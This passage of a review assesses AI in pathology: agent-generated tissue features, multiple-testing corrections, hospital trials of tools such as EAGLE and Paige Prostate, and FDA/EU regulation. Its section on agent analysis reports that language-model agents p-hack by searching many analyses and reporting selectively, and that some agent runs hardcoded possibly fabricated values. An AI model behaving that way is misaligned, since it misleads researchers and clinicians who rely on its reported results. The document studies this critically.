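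The 475 ideas led to 2,368 coded parameters, and filtering left 1,115 that didn't duplicate one another. The team applied them to more than 5,400 patients with five types of cancer (two of the lung and one each of the bowel, breast and throat). Parameters correlated with prognosis and biomarkers in all five. KUST Review lists PD-L1 and microsatellite instability among the biomarkers and reports that some of the strongest signals came from immune and supporting cells near the tumour.

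The University of Cologne's *Artificial intelligence in pathology enables a deeper understanding of cancer* (2026) describes the 18 groups of patients, or cohorts, as independent. Cohorts can be independent of one another even if none was held out for a final test. None of these three accounts gives the number of statistical tests, the correction for multiple testing, or a list of associations that appeared in one cohort and held in another. Without those details, a parameter that "correlated with prognosis" could be anything from a reliable marker to a chance correlation.

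### Code that runs but measures the wrong thing

SPARK turned 99.2% of the parameters its language models proposed into working code. That is a good programming result, but it doesn't show that the code measures the intended biology.

Suppose the idea is that some tumours keep lymphocytes out, and an agent measures this as the average distance from a tumour cell to the nearest lymphocyte. If lymphocytes are scattered at random with a density of λ, that distance is

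1 / (2√λ).

If lymphocytes are scattered at random, the average distance from a tumour cell to the nearest lymphocyte is 0.05 mm at a density of 100 lymphocytes per mm² and 0.025 mm at 400 per mm². The measured "exclusion" halves, although neither tumour is excluding lymphocytes. The parameter largely measures lymphocyte density, so it could predict survival without providing any information about exclusion.

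A simple test is to use the software to move the lymphocytes to random positions and recalculate the distance. If the real distance is much longer than the shuffled one, something other than density is keeping the cells apart.

Errors like this do occur. Bannier (2026), in *HistoAtlas*, measured 38 features on 6,745 TCGA slides from 21 cancer types, using fixed programs instead of agents. In prostate, liver and thyroid cancers, the cell detector missed many cells, which inflated the indices of dividing and dying cells. The detector had not been trained on any of these three cancers. Seven other features were ratios that became very large when the denominator was close to zero, so Bannier had to cap the extreme values.

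### Fifty-six false discoveries

Suppose every parameter measures what it should, but none of the 1,115 has any real link with survival. A researcher calculates a p-value for each, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real link, and accepts those below 0.05. On average, the number accepted will be

1,115 × 0.05 ≈ 56.

If the researcher tests each parameter against two outcomes in all five cancers, that makes 11,150 tests and about 558 false positives.

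The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 1,115 ≈ 0.000045.

This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, but it also discards many weak associations that are real.

The count must include every parameter that anyone compared with the patients' outcomes. If SPARK's filtering removed the other 1,253 parameters only because they were duplicates or unstable, leaving them out is fair. If the outcomes influenced which parameters it removed, the count should be 2,368.

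False-discovery control accepts a few false positives as long as they are a small share of the findings. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, works like this for a 5% rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 0.05 × 1/1,115, the second with 0.05 × 2/1,115, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and accept it and everything before it.

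If this method accepts exactly 100 parameters, the p-value limit is about 0.0045, 100 times the Bonferroni limit. At that limit, 1,115 tests of parameters with no real effect would produce five false positives on average, or 5% of the 100 accepted.

Bannier ran 5,623 survival tests, and 260 were significant after correction for multiple testing. About 13 of those would be false if the 5% false discovery rate holds overall. Without correction, chance alone could have produced about 281 significant results.

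### Features that move together

Tissue features are often correlated. A tumour with many lymphocytes will score high on their density, their number near the tumour's edge and their share of all cells. Correlation doesn't change the average of 56 false positives, but they tend to occur in groups. Chance variation in one set of patients can make twenty similar features significant together, so those results aren't independent evidence for one another.

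Benjamini–Hochberg provably works for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works for any correlation. It divides each limit by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,115 ≈ 7.6,

which lowers the limit for the 100th parameter from 0.0045 to 0.0006.

Even a correct false-discovery rate can mislead, because it is calculated over individual features, and several features may measure the same thing. If 95 of 100 accepted features are versions of lymphocyte density and the other five are false, the rate is 5%, as intended, but the list contains one true discovery and up to five false ones. Researchers should group similar features before they count their findings.

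Shuffling accounts for the correlations between features directly. The researcher randomly swaps survival records between patients, repeats all 1,115 tests and records the smallest p-value. After a thousand rounds, the threshold is the value that only 5% of these smallest p-values fall below. This threshold is less strict than Bonferroni's when many features are near-copies of each other.

Bannier checked 487,638 correlations between tissue features and molecular measurements, such as gene activity, by shuffling the molecular data within each type of cancer. In the real data, 18.2% were significant, and in the shuffled data none were. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median of 0.18 among the significant ones. The test rules out chance, but it can't rule out correlations created by differences between hospitals, because swapping records between hospitals destroys those too. To rule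 them out, the shuffling has to stay within each hospital.

### Searches that leave no trace in the paper

These corrections require knowing how many tests were run, which is hard to determine when an agent changes its analysis after each result. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments with no true effect and could try a new analysis in each of ten rounds. When they had access to all the data from the start, they reported a significant effect in 9.6–12.5% of experiments, about double the expected 5%. When they had to commit to each round's analysis before receiving that round's data, they reported one in 5.4–7.9%.

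A reader can't easily detect such a search from the finished paper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The two sides reached different results, even when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real effect. Nobody told the agents to aim for a particular answer, and 86% of their analyses passed a review by another AI. Human reviewers checked 40 of the analyses, and 31 passed by majority.

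Miao and colleagues propose an *m-value*, which is the probability that another reasonable analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme. If only two of 100 agents find a link with survival at least as strong as the published one, m is 0.02. The claim could still be true, but it depends on unusual analysis choices. Like repeated runs of one agent, the m-value won't reveal a mistake that all the analyses share.

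### Ideas from the literature: SAGE

Testing ideas that are more likely to be true reduces the share of findings that are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas at the 0.05 level and detect 80% of the true ones. If one idea in ten is true, they get 80 true findings and 45 false ones. If only one in a hundred is true, they get 8 true findings and about 50 false ones.

*SAGE* (Nasser, Pesantez Borja and colleagues, 2026) generates hypotheses from published research. A language model extracted statements from about 1,650 sources, mostly papers on bladder cancer, and linked them into a network of 41,053 genes, diseases, methods and other items. SAGE searches for paths through this network and turns them into hypotheses. Each hypothesis must specify the patients, the variables, the outcome, the expected direction and the data that could test it.

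This should raise the share of true ideas, but SAGE also gives extra weight to novelty and surprise when it ranks the paths, which probably lowers that share. Its novelty scores were hardly better than those of a single language model working without the network (7.3 against 7.0 out of 10, over ten runs each).

SAGE's main example combines the activity of the gene FABP5 with the number of lymphoid aggregates, clusters of immune cells on the slide. Among TCGA patients with bladder cancer, those with high FABP5 and few aggregates died sooner than those with low FABP5 and many. Nasser and colleagues call this a joint interaction, but comparing these two extreme groups can't establish one. Suppose 60% of patients with many aggregates and 40% of those with few survive for five years, whatever their FABP5 level. The extreme groups would differ by 20 percentage points even though FABP5 had no effect.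 Separating the two effects also requires data from the mixed groups, patients with high FABP5 and many aggregates and those with low FABP5 and few.

The team tested the hypothesis only on TCGA. Some of the papers behind the hypothesis may have analysed the same patients, which would make the test partly circular. Pham and Hy distinguish evidence, which includes the published observations a system draws on, from validation, which means testing the system's own output. Nasser and colleagues agree that SAGE's hypotheses need independent validation.

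### NOVA's breast cancer subtypes

Vaidya and colleagues also started from the literature when they used their agent NOVA to compare four molecular subtypes of breast cancer. NOVA first collected published knowledge about the subtypes, then analysed representative slides of each and wrote a report, which included these cell counts.

| Cell type | Luminal A | Luminal B | Basal-like | HER2-enriched |
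|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 3 | 180 | 10 | 8 |
| Inflammatory | 2 | 11 | 86 | 6 |
| Connective | 32 | 3 | 32 | 13 |
| Necrotic | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The paper describes luminal A tumours as having limited necrosis and abundant connective tissue, and basal-like tumours as having extensive necrosis and inflammation. The cell counts support only the difference in inflammation, because the two subtypes have the same number of necrotic cells and the same number of connective cells. NOVA also matched patches to written descriptions, which may have detected necrosis that the cell counts missed. But the claim about necrosis could equally have come from the papers NOVA had just read.

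The paper reports that the results closely match known findings. This agreement is weak evidence when the agent already knew those findings. A better test would hide the subtype names from NOVA until it had recorded its measurements, and include enough patients to show how much tumours of the same subtype differ. The study demonstrates a workflow but doesn't establish anything new about the subtypes.

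### Writing the plan before the code: VERITAS

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a system that must commit to an analysis plan before carrying it out. Three agents, acting as lead investigator, imaging specialist and statistician, write a plan that names the patient groups, the structures to measure, the measurements and the statistical test. Software checks the plan against the available data before the system segments the images, writes the code and runs the test.

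A fixed rule determines how the result is labelled. A significant effect in the predicted direction is "supported", and one in the opposite direction is "refuted". A result that isn't significant counts as "refuted" only if the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Otherwise, it is "underpowered". This prevents the common mistake of treating an inconclusive result as a refutation. For example, one brain tumour comparison had only 13 patients in one group and a 38% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, so its non-significant result was little evidence against the prediction.

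VERITAS was tested on 64 hypotheses about MRI scans of the heart and of brain tumours, not on tissue slides. With GPT-5.2, it reached the right label in 90.0% of runs on the heart data and 50.7% on the brain data. For the five hypotheses that needed a model with several predictors, the figure was 16%. This is worrying for pathology because survival claims usually need such a model. *Fisher-R1* (2026) also found that agents can make subtle errors even on well-defined tests.

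The plan doesn't guarantee that the code is free of fabricated values either. A scan flagged 15% of the GPT-5.2 runs for hardcoded values. The paper's text describes these as p-values, and hardcoding those would be fabrication, but a table caption describes them as significance thresholds, which can be harmless to hardcode.

### What a discovery needs

The first requirement is a locked definition of the feature, including the program, region, cut-off and any rescaling. Rescaling is easy to forget. Bannier reports each feature's effect per standard deviation, so a new hospital that used its own patients' standard deviation would be testing a slightly different measure.

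The locked feature should then be tested in a cohort that played no part in finding it, which removes most chance findings. If all 56 false positives from the earlier example were tested in a second cohort, only one or two would be significant again in the same direction. Registering the plan publicly helps less than it used to. As *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains, a researcher can immediately run a language model's analysis and revise it as often as they like. With existing slides, they could do this before registering anything. It is safer if somebody else holds the survival data until the code is final.

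The second cohort must also be large enough. The size of an effect on survival is usually given as a hazard ratio, here the factor by which the death rate changes when the feature rises by one standard deviation. For an 80% chance of confirming it at the 0.05 level, the number of deaths needed is roughly

7.85 / (ln hazard ratio)².

In *HistoAtlas*, the hazard ratio for lymphocytes among the tumour cells was 0.72 in breast cancer and 0.87 across all cancers. Confirming the breast cancer result would take a study with about 73 deaths, while confirming the result across all cancers would take one with about 400. The breast cancer estimate may be too optimistic, because effects that stand out in a large search tend to be exaggerated.

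Adjusting for known predictors shows whether a feature adds predictive information. Bannier found that patients with breast or liver cancer lived longer if they had more lymphocytes along the tumour's edge, but neither association remained significant after adjustment for age, sex, stage and hospital. Researchers should also test any new measure of where lymphocytes gather against plain lymphocyte density, which is cheaper to measure and better established.

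A claim that one feature is better than another needs a direct comparison. Bannier concludes that lymphocytes among the tumour cells predict survival better than those in the stroma. Across all cancers, however, the hazard ratios were nearly the same (0.87 and 0.89). The gap was larger in breast cancer (0.72 and 0.93), but finding one result significant and the other not doesn't prove that they differ.

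A biological check tests whether the feature reflects the proposed mechanism. In breast cancer, the measured density of lymphocytes among the tumour cells correlated with the activity of CD8A, a gene typical of certain T cells, with a coefficient of 0.59. This supports the cell counts but doesn't show that the lymphocytes improve survival. The SPARK study also used a set of 625 breast cancers in which many markers had been measured in place in the tissue, allowing closer checks of which cells are involved.

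Finally, other researchers need the code, including that for parameters that failed, so they can count the tests and rerun the feature unchanged. The code for both SPARK and *HistoAtlas* is public. Bannier has not yet tested any of the *HistoAtlas* associations outside TCGA, and the University of Cologne says SPARK still needs prospective validation.

Agents may help with this backlog. *Agentic Discovery Transfer Enables Cross-Cancer Discovery at Scale* (Cheng, Shireman and colleagues, 2026) used them to test whether findings from 121 studies held in other cancers. One lung cancer signature was also associated with survival in liver and pancreatic cancer. That work used RNA from single cells, but the same approach could test SPARK's published parameters on new slides.

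## Hospital studies that test AI findings on incoming patients

Researchers who confirm a discovery in a second cohort usually work with stored slides and known outcomes. A hospital must work with whatever tissue arrives, including biopsies that are mostly blood, and needs a result before the doctor chooses a treatment. Each study below comes closer to those conditions than the one before it.

| Study | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
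|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective study | Software runs on stored slides with known answers | Accuracy on those slides | Accuracy and speed on new cases |
| Silent trial | Software runs on new cases, but nobody uses its output in care | Accuracy, speed and breakdowns in routine work | What doctors would do with the output |
| Prospective assisted use | Pathologists use the output on real cases | Changes in diagnoses, time and extra tests | Whether AI caused them, if the comparison cases differ |
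| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients' cases get AI | Whether AI caused a difference | Effects too small or too slow for the trial to detect |

Most of the evidence is still retrospective, according to ReachMD's account of a review that combined earlier reviews.

A system can pass one stage and fail the next because each stage adds new ways to fail. Silent trials add poor slides, delays and a different mix of patients. Assisted use adds people, who may overlook a correct alert or follow a wrong one. In a randomised trial, a more accurate diagnosis may not improve outcomes if patients would have received the same treatment anyway.

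### EAGLE: from stored slides to a silent trial

Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, tested a program called EAGLE in a silent trial. EAGLE uses an H&E slide to predict whether a lung adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer, has a mutation in the gene EGFR. Patients with such a mutation should usually receive a drug that targets it before chemotherapy or immunotherapy.

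The team fine-tuned the foundation model Prov-GigaPath on 5,174 slides from 4,867 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The correct labels came from DNA sequencing of the same tissue block.

| Test set | Size | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, stored slides | 1,742 slides | 0.847 |
| Primary tumours only | – | 0.90 |
| Metastases only | – | 0.75 |
| All outside sets | 1,484 scans | 0.870 |
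| Mount Sinai, New York, three scanners | 794 scans of 294 slides | 0.870–0.884 |
| TCGA | 519 slides | 0.860 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 scans | 0.808 |
| Sahlgrenska University Hospital, Sweden | 95 slides | 0.772 |
| Silent trial, primary tumours only | 197 samples | 0.890 |

EAGLE's results were better at outside hospitals than at its own, but they may overstate how well it works elsewhere. More than half of the 1,484 outside scans come from the Mount Sinai slides, most of which the team scanned two or three times. The AUCs from the two European hospitals were lower, though both sets were small.

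The silent trial's 0.890 covers only primary tumours, so it should be compared with the 0.90 for stored slides of primary tumours and isn't an improvement on 0.847. It is still a good result, because EAGLE was about as accurate on a different kind of slide. The trial used the first slices from each block, which pathologists use for diagnosis, while the stored slides were the last slices, cut after the tissue for sequencing.

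*Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* tested EAGLE and another public EGFR model, DeepGEM, on 1,759 patients from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. EAGLE had an AUC of 0.83, but DeepGEM's AUC fell from 0.88 on TCGA to 0.68 at Dana-Farber. The researchers had first reproduced both models' published results on TCGA, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the drop.

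### How two cutoffs save 43% of the rapid tests

At Memorial Sloan Kettering, the laboratory runs a rapid test for EGFR mutations on these samples and also sequences them. During the silent trial, the median time to a result was 49 hours for the rapid test and 435 hours, or 18 days, for sequencing. The rapid test uses up tissue, leaving too little to sequence in up to a quarter of cases. EAGLE needs no extra tissue and produced a result in a median of 44 minutes.

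EAGLE gives each slide a score from 0 to 1. At the least strict setting, the proposed workflow is:

1. If the score is below 0.038, treat the sample as negative and skip the rapid test.
2. If the score is above 0.995, treat it as positive and skip the rapid test.
3. If the score is in between, run the rapid test.

The team chose three pairs of cutoffs using earlier patients, then applied them unchanged in the silent trial, which ran from May to August 2024. The accuracy figures cover the whole workflow, including the samples that would still get a rapid test.

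| Cutoffs | Tests saved, earlier patients | Tests saved, silent trial | Negative results that were right | Positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 and 0.999 | 25% | 18% | 97.1% | 100% |
| 0.023 and 0.997 | 39% | 37% | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.038 and 0.995 | 43% | 43% | 96.3% | 98.4% |
| Rapid test alone, 2022–2024 | – | – | 95.4% | 98.8% |

A 43% reduction in rapid tests means that about 85 of the 197 samples would have skipped the test. The laboratory also processed 118 metastases in those months. EAGLE isn't accurate enough for metastases, so the reduction across all 315 samples would have been about 27%.

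Judging by the percentages, the least strict workflow missed about five mutations among roughly 135 negative results. With so few misses, the 96.3% figure has a margin of error from 93.0% to 99.2%, so the workflow could be slightly worse than the rapid test alone.

Sequencing would still find a missed mutation, but more than two weeks later than a rapid test could have. By then, the patient might have started the wrong treatment. The rapid test can cause the same delay, since it detects only the common mutations and missed about 8% of all EGFR mutations between 2022 and 2024. EAGLE tended to give low scores to mutated samples that were mostly blood, contained only loose cells or came from unusual-looking tumours, including some dense with lymphocytes. One bloody sample with a mutation scored 0.43, between the cutoffs, so it would have gone to the rapid test.

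Campanella and colleagues require sequencing for positive results too, before a patient starts a targeted drug. EAGLE can't identify which EGFR mutation a tumour has, and different mutations need different drugs. Some of its false positives had mutations in other genes, such as ERBB2, that affect the cell in similar ways. Patients with very high scores face a trade-off, because if they skip the rapid test, they may wait 18 days for a drug that a rapid result could have allowed after two.

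The silent trial couldn't measure such delays, because doctors continued to act on the usual tests. The paper shows only that EAGLE's predictions remain accurate on new cases, which is less than the "real-world clinical utility" the researchers claim to have demonstrated. They call for a trial in which the predictions guide care.

Other laboratories would also have to set their own cutoffs. When the team scanned 224 Mount Sinai slides on both Philips and Aperio scanners, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.83, although the AUCs were nearly the same. With cutoffs as extreme as 0.004 and 0.999, small shifts in the score could change which samples skip the test.

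Guo and colleagues estimated similar savings for their lung model, PulmoFoundation, in 1,357 consecutive patients at a Chinese hospital. The model's average AUC over 11 tasks was 0.923. They calculated that its confident predictions could have replaced 44.5% of orders for antibody stains, and 96.6% of those predictions were right. The study was observational, so these savings are hypothetical.

### LUCAID: 93% agreement with an expert panel

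*LUCAID* (Eich, Standvoss and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that covers much more of a lung pathologist's work. It is connected to nine modules that check slide quality, outline the tumour, identify its subtype, analyse the surrounding tissue, estimate the tumour-cell percentage, score the proteins PD-L1, MET and TROP-2, and write a structured report. Users can also question the agent about the results.

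The analysis modules had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.95 against expert annotations. In a prospective test, LUCAID's "clinically actionable decisions" matched those of an expert panel 93.0% of the time. Five experienced lung pathologists each matched the same panel 68.3% to 81.1% of the time.

A lead of 12 points over the best pathologist is impressive, but the study's abstract omits the number of patients and hospitals and the definition of concordance. All of these affect the meaning of 93.0%. With 100 independent decisions, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, and with 1,000 it would be 1.6. If each patient needed six decisions and the errors were independent, LUCAID would get all six right for only

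0.93⁶ ≈ 65%

of patients. If a case counted as concordant only when every decision matched, the result would be much stronger.

If the panel saw LUCAID's output before deciding, its answers may have shifted towards LUCAID's, which would raise LUCAID's score but not the five pathologists' scores.

The reported results cover the modules and the decisions but don't measure the accuracy of the written reports or of the agent's answers to questions. A report with a correct PD-L1 score can still omit a finding or overstate its certainty. The results also compare LUCAID with pathologists, but a hospital would more likely have pathologists use it, and their accuracy with its help could be higher or lower than 93.0%.

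### CONFIDENT B: looking for cancer in lymph nodes

In the CONFIDENT B study, pathologists at University Medical Center Utrecht used AI on real patients' slides. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which examined sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes that breast cancer is likely to reach. If a pathologist finds no cancer in these nodes on H&E, Dutch guidelines call for an antibody stain that makes stray tumour cells easier to see. Each stain costs about €25, and a specimen usually needs several.

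The trial included 190 specimens from 182 patients between September 2022 and May 2023. The pathologists switched every two weeks between working with and without Visiopharm's Metastasis Detection software, which outlines suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow. With or without the software, they still used the antibody stain on every specimen that looked clear, so researchers could count the metastases that pathologists had missed on H&E.

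| Type of metastasis | Found on H&E with AI | Found on H&E without AI | Marked by the software, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrometastases (2 mm or more) | 4 of 4 | 12 of 13 | 17 of 17 |
| Micrometastases (under 2 mm) | 8 of 10 | 7 of 14 | 23 of 24 |
| Isolated tumour cells (up to 0.2 mm) | 3 of 11 | 0 of 7 | 8 of 18 |
| All | 15 of 25 | 19 of 34 | 48 of 59 |

The main outcome was the share of metastases that pathologists needed the antibody stain to find. This was 40% with AI and 44% without (relative risk 0.91), a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for metastasis size, the relative risk was 0.68, with a margin of error from 0.35 to 0.88.

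The adjustment is reasonable because the AI group happened to have fewer large, easy-to-detect metastases. At the unassisted detection rates, about 16 of the group's 25 metastases would have needed the stain, but only 10 did. However, the trial was small and not randomised case by case, which left it prone to this kind of chance imbalance, and the result now depends on the statistical model. The improvement for micrometastases, from 50% to 80%, comes from only 24 cases.

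Pathologists took 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without. A researcher measured these times with a stopwatch on 27 specimens, nearly all read by one pathologist. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues add that pathologists might look longer if they didn't know the antibody stain would follow.

The hospital saved an estimated €3,000 on stains, or roughly €32 for each specimen in the AI group. This excludes the cost of the software, which the hospital bought as part of a package. The researchers mention €1 to €3 per image as a reasonable price. At about nine slides per specimen, that comes to €9 to €27, which would use up much of the saving. Laboratories that stain every specimen in advance could save more.

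With AI, the pathologists still missed two micrometastases on H&E. One lay in burnt tissue and wasn't visible on that slide. The software had outlined the other in yellow and orange, but the pathologist overlooked it. The software made about ten marks per slide, mostly yellow, so a typical specimen had more than 90 to check. A retrospective test of the software would have counted the overlooked micrometastasis as found.

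The antibody stain caught both micrometastases that pathologists using the software had missed. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues nevertheless propose dropping the stain for patients who had no drug treatment before surgery, which they estimate would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens. They argue that the software missed no visible micrometastasis and that isolated tumour cells don't usually change these patients' treatment. But micrometastases usually do, and the pathologists missed two of ten. The trial supports using AI with the stain as a backup much better than using it without the stain.

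### Prostate biopsies in the Netherlands and England

The Utrecht group ran a similar trial on prostate biopsies from 82 patients, reported in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025). The AI group needed 45% fewer antibody stains per patient with cancer. The median reading time was longer with AI (139 seconds per slide against 112), but the difference could be due to chance.

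Some of the reduction in stains probably came from ordering them only as needed, rather than from AI. The control group got H&E and antibody stains together, while pathologists in the AI group read the H&E slide first and then ordered stains as needed. A third group that ordered stains as needed without AI would have separated the two effects.

The Articulate Pro study is larger and covers three National Health Service hospitals in England. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) collected 1,613 cases. Pathologists reported 1,049 of them with the help of Paige Prostate, a commercial program that detects and grades cancer.

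In one phase, pathologists at two of the hospitals recorded a diagnosis, then opened the AI's result and consulted a colleague to settle any important disagreement with it. They changed the diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%). Local review boards judged that five of these changes (1.3% of patients) could have affected treatment. The third hospital dropped this phase after 11 cases because it took too much time.

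The study had no independent reference diagnosis, so it can't establish how many of the 21 changes were improvements. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, also from Utrecht, explains that in studies of tumour detection, an antibody stain can reveal what the pathologist missed, but no such check is in routine use for grading. Grades can also change often, as in *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading*, where AI help changed the grade group for 30 of 182 tumour entries (16.5%). Eleven of those changes crossed the line between the two lowest groups.

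A changed diagnosis did not necessarily mean that the AI had found something the pathologist missed. In one Articulate Pro case, the diagnosis changed from benign to low-grade cancer, but the pathologist had already noticed the tiny suspicious spot. The pathologist would have ordered an antibody stain without AI, but knowing that the AI's opinion was coming changed the first reading.

The study then compared a period with AI available from the start with an earlier period without it.

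| Hospital | Odds ratio for needing antibody stains | Change in average turnaround time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 30.1 hours faster |
| B | 0.43 | 6.4 hours slower (could be chance) |
| C | 0.33 | 28.9 hours faster (could be chance) |

An odds ratio of 0.50 means that the share of cases needing the stain fell by a little less than half. If 40% of cases had needed it before, 25% would need it afterwards. The reduction at all three hospitals is good evidence that pathologists ordered fewer stains, although a before-and-after study can't rule out other causes. Hospital C also had some different pathologists in the second period.

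Turnaround time depended on each hospital's workflow. At Hospital B, a second pathologist routinely reports every case in time for a treatment meeting, so faster reading may not produce a faster report. Browning and colleagues suggest that a one-day reduction could save NHS patients 100,000 days of waiting, but this assumes that other hospitals resemble Hospital A more than Hospital B.

By the end, all eight pathologists who answered a survey were confident that tissue without an AI alert would prove benign, and they ranked this reassurance as the AI's most useful function. But in the phase with separate readings, between 17% and 23% of the cases that the AI had cleared received a final diagnosis of cancer or of a suspicious finding called atypical small acinar proliferation. Most received the second diagnosis, which pathologists often disagree about, but the result is still a good reason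 to keep examining all the tissue. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a review of the field, likewise considers the prostate evidence stronger for supervised use than for general clinical utility.

### Randomised trials and patient outcomes

None of these hospital studies randomly assigned individual patients to AI-assisted or ordinary diagnosis. The lung trial by Guo and colleagues randomised only the order of the readings with and without AI, and its results didn't guide anyone's treatment.

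Larger trials are planned. Veeva's *AI Models in Clinical Pathology Diagnosis* describes a multicentre randomised trial from Nanfang Hospital in China that will compare AI-assisted with ordinary reading on accuracy, time, report quality and confidence. Syfrah, a website with clinical trial records, lists a randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis that is due to start in March 2026 and produce its main results at the end of 2028. Its main outcome is AUC. A second trial on Syfrah has the same main outcome and also scores report quality. Neither Syfrah record lists survival, recurrence or treatment among its outcomes.

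Browning and colleagues use a six-level scale on which patient outcomes are level five and benefits to society are level six. Articulate Pro reached level four, effects on treatment decisions. Reaching level five is difficult partly because AI changes treatment for so few patients. If it did so for 1.3% of patients, as in Articulate Pro, and one in five of those patients avoided a recurrence as a result, a 10% recurrence rate would fall to 9.74%. A trial would need about 200,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

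Trials need far fewer patients when they measure outcomes that the test affects more directly. A randomised trial of EAGLE could measure the share of patients who have too little tissue left for sequencing. About 250 patients per group would be enough to detect a drop from 25% to 15%. The same trial could record how long patients wait for the right drug, including those who skip the rapid test because of a high EAGLE score.

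## Authorisation, laboratory validation and monitoring

A good hospital study doesn't by itself allow a company to sell its program or oblige a drug authority or another hospital to trust the results. These decisions are separate and rest on different evidence.

| Who decides | Question | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | May the company sell this program for this use? | Accuracy on a set of cases, and documents about design and risks |
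| A drug authority, such as the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Can a drug company use the program's scores to show that a drug works? | Agreement with expert readers on biopsies from drug trials |
| A hospital laboratory | Does the program work on our slides, scanners and patients? | A test on local cases, then regular checks |

### How a program reaches the US market

The FDA authorises a program for an *intended use*, which specifies what the program does, on which tissue and for which user. There are three main routes:

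- **510(k):** the company shows that its program is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market.
- **De Novo:** for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the company has to show safety and effectiveness without relying on an earlier product.
- **Premarket approval:** for the riskiest devices, the company has to supply clinical evidence.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reported that 668 of 691 AI devices went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

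Paige Prostate, the program in the English hospital study, was authorised through the FDA's De Novo pathway in 2021. The FDA relied on a study in which 16 pathologists read 527 prostate slides, 171 of them with cancer, with and without the program. On average, they detected cancer on 7.3% more of the cancer slides when they used the program, and their reading of benign slides didn't get worse. The study tested single slides, so it didn't measure the effect on a patient's final diagnosis, which usually depends on several slides. The program's intended use was limited to marking the spot most likely to be cancer on slides from one model of scanner, after the pathologist had read them. A US hospital that wanted to use the program for grading, or before the pathologist's first reading, would have needed other evidence.

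A company normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has allowed an exception through a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes the company expects to make, the test and pass mark for each, and the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A plan might cover a second scanner, for example, if it specifies which slides the company will rescan and how many results may differ.

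Hospital laboratories also build their own tools, known as laboratory-developed tests. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to regulate these as medical devices, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September. Federal laboratory rules still require laboratories to establish how well their tests perform.

### The European rules

In the EU, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers diagnostic pathology software and sorts products into four risk classes, from A to D. Software for diagnosing cancer is in class C, so its maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that audits the company and reviews its evidence. The evidence must cover the scientific link between the measurement and the disease, analytical performance and clinical performance. None of these requires a trial showing that patients do better. The certificate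 applies only to the stated use, such as scoring PD-L1 at the 50% cutoff with Roche's uPath.

The AI Act adds further requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI in products that need this kind of outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that "stand-alone" here refers to systems in fields such as employment and education. The later date applies to a pathology program that is a regulated diagnostic product, even if it looks like a stand-alone system.

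The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the AI Act's requirements part of the product's existing assessment. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must also specify which requirements it will limit where product law already gives equal protection. Developers therefore do not yet know the full list of requirements.

### The review of 1,357 devices

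*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI medical device, of any type, that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Only three had a trial whose main outcome was something patients experience, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

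These figures are probably too low. The researchers found the trials through registration numbers in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, so they would have missed any trial that the summaries didn't cite, including any that began after authorisation. They couldn't open some summaries, and they didn't systematically search for unregistered studies. They also classified each trial by its primary endpoint, so a trial that measured survival as a secondary outcome wouldn't have counted as one of the three.

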